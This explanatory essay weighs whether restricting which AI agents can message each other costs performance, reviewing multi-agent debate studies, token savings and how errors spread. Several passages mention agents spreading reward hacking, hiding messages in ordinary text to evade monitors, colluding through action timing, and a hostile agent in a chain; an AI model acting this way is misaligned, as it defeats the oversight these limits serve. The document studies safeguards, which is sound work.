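# Whether sparse communication among AI agents imposes a capability tax

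## What a capability tax is, and how communication among agents is limited

A capability tax is the performance an AI system loses because of a safety limit, or the extra money its operator spends to avoid that loss. The limit considered here restricts which agents in a team can read messages from which others. Restricting communication might keep a team from developing a shared aim that nobody gave it, but it might also keep the agents from helping one another. Judging the safeguard requires some idea of how large that loss is.

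The size of the loss matters because companies decide for themselves whether to keep most safeguards. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's alignment team, argued in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that companies in a highly competitive market cannot accept large taxes unless someone enforces the same standards on all of them. He thought that even a company without competitors has a reason to avoid such taxes, since a weaker product is worth less to its customers. Companies are therefore likely to drop a limit on communication that makes a team of agents noticeably worse, however good the safety case for it.

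### Agents, rounds and shared state

An agent is a language model that works toward a goal over several steps, often with tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026), a review of 141 studies, defines a multi-agent system as several agents that interact in a shared environment. The agents are often copies of one model, in which case they differ only in their instructions, what they have read so far, and the randomness in how the model picks words.

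Many experiments on communication among agents use multi-agent debate. *Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure. In the first round, each agent answers a question alone. In each later round, it reads the answers its connected peers gave in the previous round and revises its own. If the agents still disagree after the last round, a majority vote settles the answer.

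Language models process text in tokens, each a short word or a piece of a longer one, and providers charge by the token. Every message an agent receives adds to the text it must process before replying, so Li and colleagues measured the cost of a debate in input tokens. An agent that reads two answers per round costs less than one that reads five, but the saving is less than 60% because both agents also have to read the question and their instructions.

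Agents can share information without sending messages. Agents on a programming job may all edit one codebase, and other teams share a memory or a file. Such shared state can undo a limit on messages. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave teams of 4 and 16 agents a record file that listed the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round, and every agent could open it before submitting its own work. If an operator forbade all direct messages in such a team, the agents could still read one another's work in full.

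Debate experiments mostly avoid this complication. In 94.7% of the debate designs that Motger and colleagues counted, agents can access only the current debate, which typically means its messages. The graph of who can message whom therefore describes nearly everything that passes between the agents, though it describes much less for a team with a common codebase.

### Topology and density

The communication topology of a team is the graph that shows which agents can read messages from which others. A link between two agents means that each can read what the other wrote. For a team of *n* agents with *E* links, the density is

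D = 2E / (n(n − 1))

A team of *n* agents contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so *D* is the share of all possible links that exist. A sparse team has a low *D*. Li and colleagues compared teams of six agents with two-way links at densities of 1, 4/5, 3/5 and 2/5. Motger and colleagues use a more general graph with one-way links, which can also describe a chain in which each agent passes its output to the next and receives nothing back.

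In a fully connected team, every agent can read every other agent's messages, so the density is 1. In a neighbor-only arrangement, or ring, each agent exchanges messages with two fixed neighbors. A ring has as many links as agents, so its density is 2/(*n* − 1). In a hub-only arrangement, or star, a coordinator exchanges messages with all the other agents, who exchange none with one another. Its density is 2/*n* if *n* includes the coordinator.

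Isolated agents never exchange messages, so their density is 0. The operator combines their outputs at the end. The simplest method is a majority vote over the independent answers, also called self-consistency.

Each link carries two messages per round if both agents use it, one in each direction. That gives these counts:

| Arrangement | Density, 6 agents | Messages per round, 6 agents | Density, 100 agents | Messages per round, 100 agents |
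|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 1 | 30 | 1 | 9,900 |
| Neighbor-only (ring) | 0.40 | 12 | 0.02 | 200 |
| Hub-only (star) | 0.33 | 10 | 0.02 | 198 |
| Isolated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The number of messages grows with the square of the team's size in a fully connected team, but only in proportion to the team's size in a ring. A ring of six agents therefore uses 60% fewer messages than a fully connected team of the same size, and a ring of 100 uses 98% fewer. Because the larger ring is much more restrictive, a good result for six agents at a density of 0.4 is weak evidence about 100 agents at 0.02.

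Density also doesn't measure how far apart the agents are. The ring and the star of 100 agents have almost the same density. In the star, a discovery by one agent can reach everybody in two rounds through the coordinator. In the ring, it moves one place per round in each direction and needs 50 rounds to reach the far side, provided that every agent on the way passes it on. But the star depends on its coordinator, which has to read 99 messages per round. Motger and colleagues call the center of a star a bottleneck and a single point of failure.

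Most researchers use full connection. It accounts for 72.2% of the 151 debate designs in the review by Motger and colleagues, though that figure includes debates between two agents, which can exchange messages only if they are fully connected. Another 23.2% use an explicit network such as a chain, ring, star or tree. The reviewers concluded that the field had settled on full connection by convention, without systematic comparison, so its popularity is poor evidence that agents need all those links.

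### Why anyone would limit the links

A bad goal, bad habit or error that starts in one agent can reach the others only through a path of communication links. Removing links leaves fewer, longer paths. There is some experimental evidence that such problems spread. Vaid found that cheating on programming tasks passed from neighbor to neighbor in networks of 256 agents.

The other reason to limit communication is to make supervision easier. Detecting improper coordination among agents requires monitoring the channels between them, and a ring of 100 agents has far fewer channels than a fully connected team. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, warn that comprehensive monitoring of a large system produces more data than traditional auditing can handle. Agents may also hide messages inside ordinary-looking text, which makes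 each channel harder to check. Having fewer channels reduces the monitor's workload when agents write separate messages to separate recipients. But if every agent posts one answer per round for others to read, the monitor has 100 texts to read per round in either arrangement.

Idowu and colleagues adapt the rules that governments use against cartels to AI agents. In one adaptation, modeled on sealed bids, agents act without seeing what the others are doing at that moment. Designers can also filter out messages unrelated to the task, give agents views of the situation that only partly overlap, or close off shared memory. The main drawback, which Idowu and colleagues acknowledge, is that restrictions that prevent harmful coordination also hinder legitimate cooperation on shared tasks.

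The safety benefit is uncertain too. Agents that cannot talk may still coordinate through the timing or order of their actions, as Idowu and colleagues point out. Restrictions can also scatter the evidence across a system, make monitoring take more work, and leave an agent with no easy way to report what it has seen. These arguments rest more on analogy with human markets than on findings about teams of language models. They still give reason to doubt that fewer links always make a system safer, and a limit with doubtful benefits justifies even less loss of capability.

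### From alignment tax to capability tax

The idea of such a tax is older than the name, and Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) described it in terms of time. In *aligning adds time*, Yudkowsky, a writer and AI researcher, proposed that a responsible project to build an advanced AI would take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever was less, than a project that cut every corner but had the same ideas and similar computing power. He based the comparison on engineering examples such as space probes that nobody can correct after launch and NASA software that cost a hundred times as much per line as ordinary code.

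Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the term to an August 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, and reports that he credited Yudkowsky with the idea. Christiano meant the gap between an AI that is "robustly trying to do what I want" and one that is simply competent. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *alignment tax*, he thought people could either get developers to accept the tax, through persuasion or agreements among them, or look for methods that reduce it.

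Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) soon measured this tax in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They gave language models of very different sizes a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 example conversations, to make them behave as helpful and honest assistants. The prompt made the small models worse at tasks such as writing code, but the large ones did about as well with it as without it.

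In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 on human ratings of its answers, and its scores fell on several public tests, including question answering and translation from French. They called this an alignment tax and removed much of it by mixing in some of the model's original kind of training. The tax depended on the size of the model in one case and the training recipe in the other. Any tax from limiting communication probably depends on such details too, so a single figure for sparse teams would not mean much.

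Leike separates the performance an aligned model loses from the cost of developing it and from the delay before it can go on sale. For links among agents the loss of performance is probably the largest of these, since changing who can message whom takes little engineering. Let S(open) be the success rate of a team in which all agents can message one another, and S(limited) the success rate of the same team under the limit, with the same budget. Then

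capability tax = 1 − S(limited) / S(open)

Suppose the open team solves 80 tasks out of 100 and the ring solves 76. The tax is 1 − 76/80, or 5%. The formula uses a ratio because the same gap matters more when the open team solves fewer tasks. A fall from 20 solved tasks to 16 is also a loss of four, but a tax of 20%.

The same loss can also be measured as a cost. Leike considered it more natural to ask how much extra computing a safer model needs to match the performance of the less safe one. If the safer model always has to produce two answers and keep the better, the tax is 100%. For a team of agents, the cost version is C(limited)/C(open) − 1, where *C* is the spending needed to reach a given success rate. The size of the loss in success does not determine the cost of repairing it. A few more rounds can sometimes repair a small loss cheaply. But if an agent cannot see a necessary fact,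 it gains nothing by trying again, so no amount of spending repairs the loss and the cost version has no finite value.

Both versions of the tax can also be negative, which means that the limit helps. If the ring solves 84 tasks and the open team 80, the tax is −5%. The entry *Alignment Tax* on the forum LessWrong treats a tax of zero as the best case. Leike had already noted that alignment training sometimes raises a model's test scores, and *The case for a negative alignment tax* discusses whether such cases are plausible more generally. Negative taxes are easy to imagine for teams of agents, because agents that read fewer answers use fewer tokens and have fewer chances to copy the same mistake.

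### Two comparisons that mislead

The formula compares a limited team only with an open one, so it can miss a better option. Suppose that a ring and a fully connected team both solve 80 tasks while a single agent solves 85. The tax on the ring is zero, yet a company with that kind of work would do better with the single agent. Similarly, if a majority vote over the answers of isolated agents does as well as the open team, the company could remove every link without losing performance, even if a ring does worse. Li and colleagues included both a single agent and a majority vote among their baselines, which makes their results more useful here than a comparison of two topologies alone.

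Comparisons can also mislead when one team uses more computation than the other. Six agents that debate for three rounds write 18 answers and read one another's text, while a majority vote over six independent agents needs only six answers. If the debate wins, the extra computation may be the only reason. Similarly, a fully connected team processes more tokens than a ring over the same number of rounds, so a fair test would allow both the same number of tokens, which would give the ring more rounds or agents. If an experiment fixes the number of rounds instead, readers need the token counts as well as the success rates.

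Comparisons across studies are even less reliable. Motger and colleagues count roughly a dozen design decisions in any debate, which interact and which researchers often leave unstated. A ring in one paper and a fully connected team in another may differ in their models, prompts and voting rules as well as in their links. The best evidence on the tax comes from experiments that change only the links.

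## Debate with two neighbors instead of the whole group

Much of the evidence that AI agents can communicate less without performing worse comes from multi-agent debate. Li and colleagues at Google reported in 2024 that six agents did about as well when each read messages from two neighbors as when each read messages from the whole group. Later experiments have mostly produced similar results, at least for short questions with a definite answer. But agents that exchanged no messages often did just as well in these experiments, which makes the result harder to interpret.

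### How a debate runs

In one example, six agents, all copies of one model, work on a math problem in a ring. Each agent first receives the problem alone. Li and colleagues' instructions ask for an explanation of at most 100 words, ending in a single number.

In the second round, each agent receives its two neighbors' solutions, including the reasoning, followed by the full problem again, and writes a new solution. Later rounds work the same way until the final vote.

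Suppose only agent 1 solves the problem at first. Agents 2 and 6 read its solution in round 2. If it convinces them, agents 3 and 5 read it from them in round 3, and agent 4 on the far side reads it in round 4. In a fully connected team, all five would have read it in round 2. A ring could therefore lose accuracy because the debate ends before the right answer reaches every agent. Wrong answers also spread more slowly in a ring, which is one reason dense groups can do worse.

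### Seven tests at four densities

Li and colleagues varied how many other agents each agent could read, from five (full connection) to four, three and two (a ring). GPT-3.5 worked on one type of algebra problem from the MATH collection and on grade-school word problems from GSM8K. GPT-4o answered MathVista questions, which combine mathematics with images. In the remaining tests, GPT-3.5 and the small open model Mistral 7B compared two dialogues and guessed which dialogue human raters had found more helpful or less harmful.

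Each GPT experiment used 100 questions and each Mistral experiment used 500. Most of the random variation came from the first round, so the researchers reused one set of first-round answers for every topology. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | Vote, no debate | Fully connected | Density 4/5 | Density 3/5 | Ring (2/5) | Input tokens saved by ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
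| MATH subset, GPT-3.5 | 60.0 | 64.0 ± 1.4 | 67.5 ± 2.0 | 63.0 ± 1.8 | 66.0 ± 2.3 | 41.5% |
| GSM8K, GPT-3.5 | 80.0 | 84.5 ± 1.5 | 83.5 ± 0.5 | 86.5 ± 1.5 | 84.5 ± 0.8 | 43.6% |
| MathVista, GPT-4o | 53.0 | 58.2 ± 1.5 | 57.8 ± 1.9 | 55.4 ± 0.9 | 59.4 ± 0.6 | 33.1% |
| Helpfulness, GPT-3.5 | 57.0 | 58.5 ± 1.7 | 59.0 ± 1.8 | 57.0 ± 1.6 | 59.0 ± 1.4 | 50.0% |
| Helpfulness, Mistral 7B | 62.6 | 65.5 ± 0.6 | 65.6 ± 0.9 | 64.6 ± 0.6 | 66.6 ± 0.5 | 53.5% |
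| Harmlessness, GPT-3.5 | 67.0 | 67.5 ± 0.6 | 67.0 ± 0.8 | 67.5 ± 1.0 | 68.5 ± 0.7 | 53.3% |
| Harmlessness, Mistral 7B | 60.0 | 60.7 ± 0.3 | 62.2 ± 0.2 | 60.4 ± 0.4 | 61.7 ± 0.2 | 52.2% |

The ring matched the fully connected team on GSM8K and scored slightly higher on the other six tests, so its capability tax was between zero and about −3%. Smaller checks on GSM8K gave similar results. With four agents, the ring scored 82.7% and the fully connected team 81.7%. When six agents saw each possible message with a probability of 2/5, they scored 84.0%, against 84.5% for full connection. The result therefore does not seem to depend on the exact shape of the ring.

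The shape of the network mattered more when the agents differed in ability. Li and colleagues arranged one GPT-3.5 agent and five Mistral agents in a star for the harmlessness test. The team scored 67.0% with the stronger model at the center and 65.8% with it at the edge, where its answers needed an extra round to reach the other agents.

The ring cuts messages by 60% but tokens by less, because of the fixed text that every agent reads. Let *F* be the length of that text per round and *m* the length of one message. An agent reads *F* + 5*m* in the fully connected team and *F* + 2*m* in the ring, so

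saving = 3m / (F + 5m)

The measured saving of 41.5% on the MATH subset implies that *F* is about 2.2*m*, so the fixed text is about as long as two messages. The same value predicts savings of 14% and 28% at the two middle densities, close to the measured 14.6% and 29.2%. Images add to the fixed text, which is why the saving on MathVista was only 33.1%, compared with 40.6% without the image tokens. The saving was largest on the preference tests, where the debate prompt did not repeat the two dialogues.

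The fixed text matters less in larger teams. With the same *F*, a ring of 100 agents would save about 96% of the input tokens. These percentages don't include output tokens, and agents in a ring write as many answers per round as agents in a fully connected team.

### How small a loss these tests can detect

The spreads in the table appear to come from repeated debates on the same questions, so they don't include the variation from which questions were sampled. With 100 questions, that variation is large.

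When two teams answer the same questions, only the questions that one team gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference in their accuracy. If these make up a share *d* of the *n* questions, the standard error of that difference is roughly √(d/n). Assuming *d* is 10%, the standard error with 100 questions is 3.2 percentage points, and the 95% margin of error is about ±6 points.

On the MATH subset, the ring's 2-point lead is therefore compatible with a true loss of about 4 points, or a tax of more than 6%. Shrinking the margin of error to 2 points would take about 960 questions. Holding the first-round answers fixed helps because the teams then differ on fewer questions, but it doesn't enlarge the sample.

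Accuracy also does not change steadily with density. The team at density 3/5 had the lowest score of the four in five of the seven tests and the highest in one. It is hard to see why reading three agents would be worse than reading two or four. The dip may be due to chance or to the particular graph. Either way, the tests are not enough to identify the best density. The agreement across all seven tests makes a large loss from the ring unlikely, but a loss of a few percent remains possible.

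Gou and Liu (2026), in *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus*, did find a small loss. They also used six GPT-3.5 agents, but tested them on 300 questions from each of three datasets. The ring scored 80.1% on GSM8K, against 82.0% for the fully connected team. It scored 74.3% against 76.8% on logic questions, and 82.0% against 83.5% on commonsense questions. The capability tax was therefore 2% to 3% of the fully connected team's score.

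The teams in this comparison probably differed in message length or number of rounds as well as in their links, because the ring used about 70% fewer tokens and removing links alone can save at most 60%. Gou and Liu tested their own method, in which each agent reads the two peers whose messages look most useful. It beat full connection on all three datasets, scoring 84.3% on GSM8K. Careful selection may recover what a fixed ring loses, but the method also shortens messages and weights the final vote.

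In a third comparison, *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) ran teams of five agents on seven benchmarks with two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B. Averaged over the benchmarks, the sparse and fully connected teams scored within about one point of each other, whether the debate lasted two, three or five rounds. The exception was a test of formal logic, on which the sparse team scored 4 to 8 points lower in all six comparisons. All six used the same 126 questions, so they are weaker evidence than six independent tests would be.

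Choi and colleagues found a much larger loss for teams in which a central agent combined the others' answers. After two rounds, these teams averaged 65.5% with Qwen, against 73.8% for fully connected teams, and 60.9% against 69.3% with Llama. These are capability taxes of 11% and 12%, and both scores are below those of a single agent. The loss more likely came from relying on one small model to merge the answers correctly than from low density, since the other sparse teams did well.

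### Random peers and shorter debates

*Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also tested sparse debate with newer models, using teams of eight agents that each read two peers per round. The main experiments ran GPT-4o-mini on five benchmarks of science, mathematics and general knowledge. Further tests on three of those benchmarks included GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 Luna.

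After 14 rounds, agents in a fixed ring averaged 76.3%, and agents given two new random peers each round averaged 76.9% with almost the same number of tokens. More elaborate methods, including one that learned which links to keep, did no better overall. Stopping early had a far larger effect on token use. Random-peer debates that ended after three rounds averaged 77.3% and used about 12,000 tokens per question, compared with about 57,000 for 14 rounds.

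The study's main comparisons don't include a fully connected team, so they can't be used to measure the ring's capability tax. The study does offer some evidence of how little debate these questions need. With GPT-5.6 Luna, accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions was 58.7% after three rounds and 54.7% after 14. But GPT-4.1 did better with more rounds on GSM8K, scoring 91.3% after three and 96.0% after 14.

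Some of these differences are probably noise. GPT-4o-mini scored 43.3% on the graduate-level questions in separate three-round runs, but 48.7% when Wang and colleagues cut longer debates off after three rounds. This 5-point gap between two versions of nearly the same experiment is larger than the difference in average score between any two of their topologies.

Agents read two others per round with either random peers or a fixed ring, but the two arrangements differ greatly as safeguards. With random peers, 14 rounds include 13 exchanges, which give an agent a 1 − (5/7)¹³, or about 99%, chance of reading a particular teammate at least once. In the fixed ring, an agent never directly reads more than two teammates. The ring is therefore the better choice for an operator who wants to keep agents apart, and the similar scores suggest that it sacrifices little performance in long debates. The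 three-round result is less reassuring about the ring because it comes from random peers. In a fixed ring of eight, three rounds are too few for an agent to learn anything from the three teammates farthest away.

### Debate against a simple vote

Choi and colleagues argue that communication adds little to a team's accuracy in debate, because a majority vote over the agents' first answers accounts for most of the gain. If so, removing most of the communication should barely lower accuracy. The low tax on the ring would then be unsurprising, and it would be weak evidence about tasks on which agents need one another.

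In their experiments, voting averaged 76.9% with Qwen, against 73.8% for the best fully connected debate. With Llama, the figures were 72.4% and 69.3%. The Qwen result depends largely on one test of 100 arithmetic problems, on which voting scored 99% and debate 76%. Without that test, voting averages 73.2% and debate 73.4% with Qwen, while voting still leads by about 2.5 points with Llama.

They also offer a mathematical explanation. Their model represents an agent's belief as a set of counts, one for each possible answer. Say an agent starts with three counts for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so it answers correctly 60% of the time. It then reads five answers from agents with the same belief and adds one count for each. On average, three of those answers are right, so the expected share of right counts is (3 + 3)/(5 + 5), which is still 60%.

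Agents' accuracy in a debate behaves like a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. Individual debates may move toward the truth or away from it, but the average agent does not improve. Choi and colleagues found that the agents' mean accuracy stayed nearly flat from round to round.

The same arithmetic works for a ring, where each agent reads two answers. On average, 1.2 of those are right, and (3 + 1.2)/(5 + 2) is again 60%. So in this model, the number of links doesn't affect the average agent's accuracy.

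Voting helps in the model because independent errors partly cancel out. Five independent agents, each right 60% of the time when choosing between two answers, produce a correct majority about 68% of the time. If they first talk until they all agree, the vote adds nothing, and the majority's accuracy can fall back toward 60%. Debate can therefore do worse than voting without debate, even when it leaves the average agent as accurate as before.

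Other experiments point the same way:

- Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, tested five debate methods with four models on nine benchmarks. No method beat a single agent reasoning step by step in more than 20% of the 36 combinations, and voting usually did better still.
- *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) reports a test of small models in which three agents debated for three rounds. They beat a single agent by 3 to 7 points on three benchmarks. Against a vote over nine independent answers, which used the same budget, the lead vanished, and on commonsense questions the vote won by 2.3 points.
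- Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, compared voting and debate in 980 settings with five open models. Voting matched or beat debate in 93% of them. Debate was ahead by a statistically significant margin in 0.5%, voting in 57%.

The last result comes with a condition that favors voting. Nguyen and colleagues gave every agent a fixed number of tokens, its window, to cover both what it reads and what it writes. An agent in a fully connected team of *n* has this much room left for reasoning:

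room = window − question − overhead − (n − 1) × message length

With a window of 1,200 tokens, voting beat debate by an average of 42 points, largely because the debating agents had too little room to finish their answers. The lead fell below one point at 6,000 tokens. A small window would be less of a problem in a ring, where each agent reads only two messages however large the team is. With eight agents and messages of 200 tokens, each agent reads 1,400 tokens in a fully connected team and 400 in a ring. Nguyen and colleagues also mention a study by Wunderlich and colleagues in which debate came out ahead when each agent had its own context instead of a shared one.

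### Replies in defense of debate

The results from Li and colleagues seem to contradict the case for voting. Debate beat voting by 4 points on the MATH subset and by 4.5 on GSM8K. Temperature, a setting that controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, may explain part of the gap. Li and colleagues lowered it to 0.25 for the text problems to get steadier results, while Choi and colleagues left it at 1. A low temperature makes answers more alike, and voting works well only when they vary. The debates also used more computation than voting did.

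There are better reasons to think that debate can help. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts the martingale argument with a proof by Hu and colleagues that debate can outperform a majority vote under certain conditions. The two results start from different assumptions, so they can both be correct. The martingale argument assumes that agents weigh every answer they read equally, but an agent that could recognize good reasoning would give well-reasoned answers more weight.

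*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* points out that, even in the neutral case, debate can change how similar the agents' answers are, which affects the final vote.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, tried to give agents that ability. They accept that ordinary debate often does worse than voting, so they changed how it works. They sampled ten first answers and started the debate from the five that differed most, which made it more likely that at least one agent began with the right answer. They also trained the models to give each answer a confidence score from 0 to 10 and to take the other agents' scores into account. If confident answers are more often right, the expected belief in the right answer rises from round to round.

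With both changes, debate beat voting on every reported benchmark for two small models. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B scored 93.2%, against 90.8% for voting and 84.7% for ordinary debate. On graduate-level science questions, Llama3.1-8B scored 35.2%, against 29.0% for voting and 31.6% for ordinary debate. The comparison is not entirely fair to voting, which used five answers and no extra training. Still, it suggests that debate is weak partly because of how agents use what they read.

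Mixing different models may also help. Zhang and colleagues found that all the debate methods they tested improved when agents could draw on several models. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, mixed teams overturned 64% of wrong first-round majorities, while teams of identical agents overturned 43%. Nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange of answers, which fits the finding that three rounds are often enough.

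These improvements could raise the tax on sparse communication, because missing a message should hurt performance more when messages are more useful. Zhu and colleagues tested only fully connected teams, so it is unknown whether their gains would hold in a ring.

Models that reason at length before answering may have the opposite effect. Bertalanic and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, found that one such model, Qwen3-8B, changed its answer in only 2% to 6% of cases, while ordinary models of similar size did so in 42% to 90%. An agent that rarely changes its answer loses little by reading fewer messages, but it also gains little from debate. On hard math problems, debate used about 22,300 tokens per question, compared with 12,500 when the agents checked their own work alone.

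For identical agents and short questions, the evidence suggests that voting does as well as debate or better when both have the same budget. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports a slight average lead for debate, with many wins and losses canceling out. A company with this kind of work could often isolate its agents completely with almost no loss in performance. Full isolation limits communication more than a ring does, and it costs less.

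### Every agent sees the whole question

In all of these experiments, each agent receives everything it needs to answer. In the math debates that Li and colleagues ran, the prompt repeats the full problem in every round. A neighbor's message contains another attempt at the same problem, so an agent that misses the message can still solve the problem alone. The low tax on the ring therefore applies to tasks of this kind, not to tasks in which each agent holds facts that the others lack.

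## What spreads along the links: errors, corrections and cheating

The ring's slight lead in most of Li and colleagues' tests could be due to chance, but there are also reasons to expect sparse teams to do better. Messages carry mistakes as well as corrections, and an agent that reads a persuasive mistake may give up a right answer. Links also make the agents' answers more alike, which leaves the team with fewer different attempts to choose from.

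### One confident error among six agents

Suppose five of six agents have solved a problem correctly, but agent 1 has a wrong answer and defends it with great confidence. Each of the other agents has a 50% chance of adopting the wrong answer when first exposed to it, and otherwise rejects it permanently.

In a fully connected team, all five other agents read the error in round 2. There is a 50% chance that at least three of them adopt it, which gives the wrong answer at least four of the six votes. In a ring, only agents 2 and 6 read the error in round 2, so the wrong answer can get at most three votes and cannot win a majority if the debate ends there. If the debate continues, those two agents pass the error on only if they have adopted it. By round 4 the error can have reached every agent, and the chance of a wrong majority is 31%.

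The same arithmetic applies to right answers. If agent 1 is the only one with the right answer and argues for it well, that answer wins a majority 50% of the time in the fully connected team and 31% of the time in the ring. Extra links spread whatever is persuasive, so they help when persuasive answers are usually right.

Suppose instead that each agent adopts the most common answer among its own and those it reads, and that agents 1 and 2 have made the same mistake. In the fully connected team, each of them reads four right answers and switches. In the ring, agent 1 reads one right answer and one wrong one, so counting its own answer, the mistake has a two-to-one majority. Agent 2 is in the same position, so both stay wrong however long the debate lasts. The final vote is still correct, but the missing links have kept the two agents from correcting their mistake.

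Language models probably do some of both. *CortexDebate* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that self-assured agents tend to dominate debates, which suggests that an agent's confidence often matters more than how many agents share its view. The paper also reports that agents lose track of what matters when they have too much to read, so a dense network can lower accuracy in this way too.

### Tracing one answer through the network

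Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, measured how far errors and insights travel among real models. They had six GPT-3.5 agents with different roles answer questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. The agents spoke in a fixed order within each round. In the densest graph, each agent read the answers of all the agents before it. In the sparsest, a chain, each agent read only the answer just before its own. A chain of six has 5 of the 15 possible links, a density of 0.33.

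To trace errors, the researchers took 500 questions the team of agents had answered correctly, changed one agent's instructions so that it gave a wrong answer, and checked whether the team's final answer was now wrong. To trace insights, they took 500 questions the team had got wrong and put the correct answer into one agent's prompt. They repeated both tests on graphs between the two extremes, removing or adding links step by step.

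They scored each graph on each question by the formula

effect = (1/N) × Σ (flipᵢ / √dᵢ)

*N* is the number of agents, *dᵢ* is the number of links agent *i* has, and *flipᵢ* is 1 if changing agent *i*'s answer changes whether the team is right, and 0 otherwise. The square root discounts agents with many links because they have more chances to influence others.

A planted error had the most effect in the full graph and up to 19% less in the chain. A planted right answer had the least effect in the chain and 10.5% more in the full graph. Accuracy was highest at intermediate densities, where the graph blocked many errors but still let most right answers through.

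The discount makes both differences look smaller than they are. Each agent in the full graph has five links, so its weight is 0.45, while the average weight in the chain is 0.80. If every agent were equally likely to flip the outcome, a 19% lower score would mean that planted errors changed the final answer about 55% less often in the chain than in the full graph, and planted right answers would change it about twice as often in the full graph as in the chain. Density therefore strongly affects how much one agent can influence a team.

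It has a smaller effect on accuracy, because lost insights offset avoided errors. Shen and colleagues also compared the two extremes on 1,000 MMLU questions, again with GPT-3.5:

| Agents | Accuracy, chain | Accuracy, full graph | Tax on the chain | Cost, chain | Cost, full graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63.3% | 61.8% | −2.4% | $4.18 | $5.78 |
| 7 | 64.6% | 62.2% | −3.8% | $10.04 | $14.49 |
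| 9 | 65.1% | 62.7% | −3.8% | $15.38 | $31.67 |

The margin of error here is about ±2 points, estimated the same way as for the debate tests. Each of the three gaps is close to that margin, though all favor the chain.

The researchers then built a method, EIB-Learner, that designs a graph for each question. One small neural network simulates how messages spread in a chain, and another simulates how they spread in a full graph. Each estimates which pairs of agents should be connected, and the method combines the two estimates with weights that depend on the question. With GPT-4o agents, EIB-Learner averaged 91.4% over six benchmarks, compared with 85.3% for random graphs, 84.5% for chains and 82.2% for full graphs.

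In the same test, an ordinary fully connected debate averaged 87.5%, more than any of the fixed sparse graphs, which complicates the case against density. The likely reason is that all the agents in a debate first answer alone, whereas agents in the full graph speak in turn, so most of them read someone else's answer before working out their own. Some of the harm that the study attributes to density may therefore come from agents reading each other's answers too early, which an operator could fix without removing any links.

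### Where sparse graphs are fragile

A chain reduces the average influence of an error but depends heavily on each agent in it. When Shen and colleagues inserted hostile instructions into one agent, the accuracy of simple sparse graphs such as chains and trees fell by up to 11.8%, compared with 1.24% for EIB-Learner's graphs. An agent late in a chain sees only one message, so a hostile agent just before it can replace everything the earlier agents worked out.

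Ordinary small errors can also build up in a chain. In *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Parks and Alharthi, 2026), copies of the open model Qwen2.5-7B updated a small record through 12 steps by fixed rules. In the chain, one agent carried out each step and passed the record on. In the star, four agents proposed each update and a judge combined their proposals. In the mesh, four agents criticized one another's proposals and then voted. The accumulated error averaged 2,094 in the chain, 1,184 in the star and 1,241 in the mesh.

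Averaging explains the size of the gap. The mean of *k* independent errors is typically smaller than a single error by a factor of √*k*, so combining four proposals per step should halve the error. But the star and the mesh also made several times as many model calls as the chain, so the experiment is better evidence for checking each step than for adding links. The star was also more sensitive to disturbances in the input, which changed its final result almost twice as much as the chain's.

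Both problems are less severe in a ring, because each agent hears from two neighbors and no agent sits at the center. Low density alone doesn't determine how well a team withstands a bad member.

### Learning which links to cut

Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Cut the Crap*, developed a method called AgentPrune that tries to remove only the links a team can do without. It considers links within a round as well as links that carry answers into the next round, and it works as follows:

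1. Every link starts with the same weight, 0.5.
2. The team answers 5, 10 or 20 training questions, each of them with ten different sampled graphs. Links with higher weights are more likely to appear in a graph.
3. The method raises the weights of links that appear in successful graphs. A penalty also pushes the weights toward simple patterns, which the researchers expected to weaken noisy or malicious messages.
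4. It removes the 30% or 50% of links with the lowest weights and keeps the remaining graph for all further questions.

The main tests used five GPT-4 agents, and some of the others used GPT-3.5. Both models are far behind current ones. The tests covered MMLU, GSM8K, three more sets of math problems, and HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. A program can check the answers to all of these, which the training phase requires.

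On MMLU, AgentPrune cost $5.6 and achieved results comparable to those of a rival system that cost $43.7. The expensive system was GPTSwarm, which spends heavily on optimizing its own graph, so an ordinary team could not expect to save nearly that much. The researchers also added AgentPrune to GPTSwarm and to AutoGen, another framework for running teams of agents. This reduced input tokens by 28.1% to 72.8%:

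| Framework and benchmark | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Input tokens saved | Money saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, MMLU | 82.1% | 82.8% | 28.1% | 19% |
| AutoGen, HumanEval | 85.4% | 86.7% | 36.0% | 17% |
| GPTSwarm, MMLU | 84.0% | 83.1% | 67.6% | 52% |
| GPTSwarm, HumanEval | 88.5% | 89.0% | 72.8% | 48% |

The capability tax in these four cases is between about −1.5% and 1%. The savings in money are smaller than the savings in tokens because pruning mainly reduces what agents read, and providers also charge for what agents write.

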